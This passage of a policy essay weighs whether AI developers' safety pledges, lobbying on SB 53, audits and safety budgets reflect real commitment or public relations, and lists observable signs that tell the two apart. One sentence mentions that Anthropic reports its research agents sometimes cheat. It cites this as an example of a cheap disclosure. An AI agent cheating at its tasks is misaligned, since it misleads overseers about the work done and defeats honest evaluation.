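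Holding companies to their promises may also lead them to promise less. Anthropic made more detailed commitments in its voluntary policy than in the one that California can enforce. Critics who attack only broken promises will favor companies that never made any, so they should press those companies too.

Research done from mixed motives can still be valuable. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent for free. This gave Volvo a reputation that helped it sell cars, and the belts saved lives whatever the company's reasons were. Anthropic had a stake in Chen and colleagues' study of automated alignment research, but other researchers can repeat most of the study's experiments on open models.

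This reply depends on outsiders being able to check the work, and they can't check a study that a company never publishes. It also doesn't cover research that is sound but irrelevant, such as much of what the tobacco industry paid for. And useful research doesn't count in favor of a pledge if the company would have done it anyway.

The charge about shutting out rivals is best judged rule by rule. The main duties in SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, exempt small developers, so the law does little to keep out start-ups. Critics also complain that Anthropic can comply with a thin document. If so, the law costs Anthropic little and will not stop a competitor of similar size. The charge would be much stronger against a company that lobbied for expensive duties without an exemption for small developers.

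### Signs that would tell the explanations apart

Outsiders can't observe sincerity, but they can observe what a company does when safety and profit conflict.

| What to watch | Points to a real commitment | Points to public relations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavorable results | The company publishes findings that hurt sales or delay a release | Only reassuring findings appear |
| Outside audit | Auditors choose what to examine and publish their disagreements | Auditors check that the company followed its own procedures |
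| Use by rivals | The company releases methods that any developer can use | It keeps the most useful methods secret |
| Critical grantees | Researchers who criticize the company get money and access again | Their funding or access ends |
| Lobbying | The company backs rules that cost it more than they cost small developers | It backs rules that small developers can't afford, or offers promises in place of rules |
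| A fall in revenue | Safety keeps its share of the research budget | Safety takes the largest cut |

Publishing unfavorable results is at present the most useful sign that a developer's safety spending is more than public relations, but some results are stronger evidence than others. Anthropic loses little when it reports that its research agents sometimes cheat, but it would lose customers if it reported that its newest model was less safe than a competitor's. Outsiders also need to know which studies a developer has not published. Medical researchers address this problem by registering clinical trials before they begin, and a developer could likewise publish a list of its planned safety evaluations. If the list included 20 evaluations and the developer published 12 reports, readers could ask about the other eight.

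Accepting an audit is weaker evidence of a sincere safety commitment than it seems, given Responsible Care's experience with compulsory audits. An AI developer should get more credit for letting auditors test its models and measure the resources its safety teams received than for letting them read its policies.

No frontier developer has yet shown what it would do with its safety budget in a bad year. thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue growth over the third quarter of 2026 at 45%, and considers that disappointing. If a developer's R&D budget fell from $6 billion to $4 billion, a proportional cut would shrink safety research with a 7.5% share from $450 million to $300 million. A cut to $150 million would halve the share, and would suggest that managers had seen safety as a luxury. Canceling a training run would raise the share without adding any safety spending, so it also matters whether the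 safety teams kept their staff and chips.
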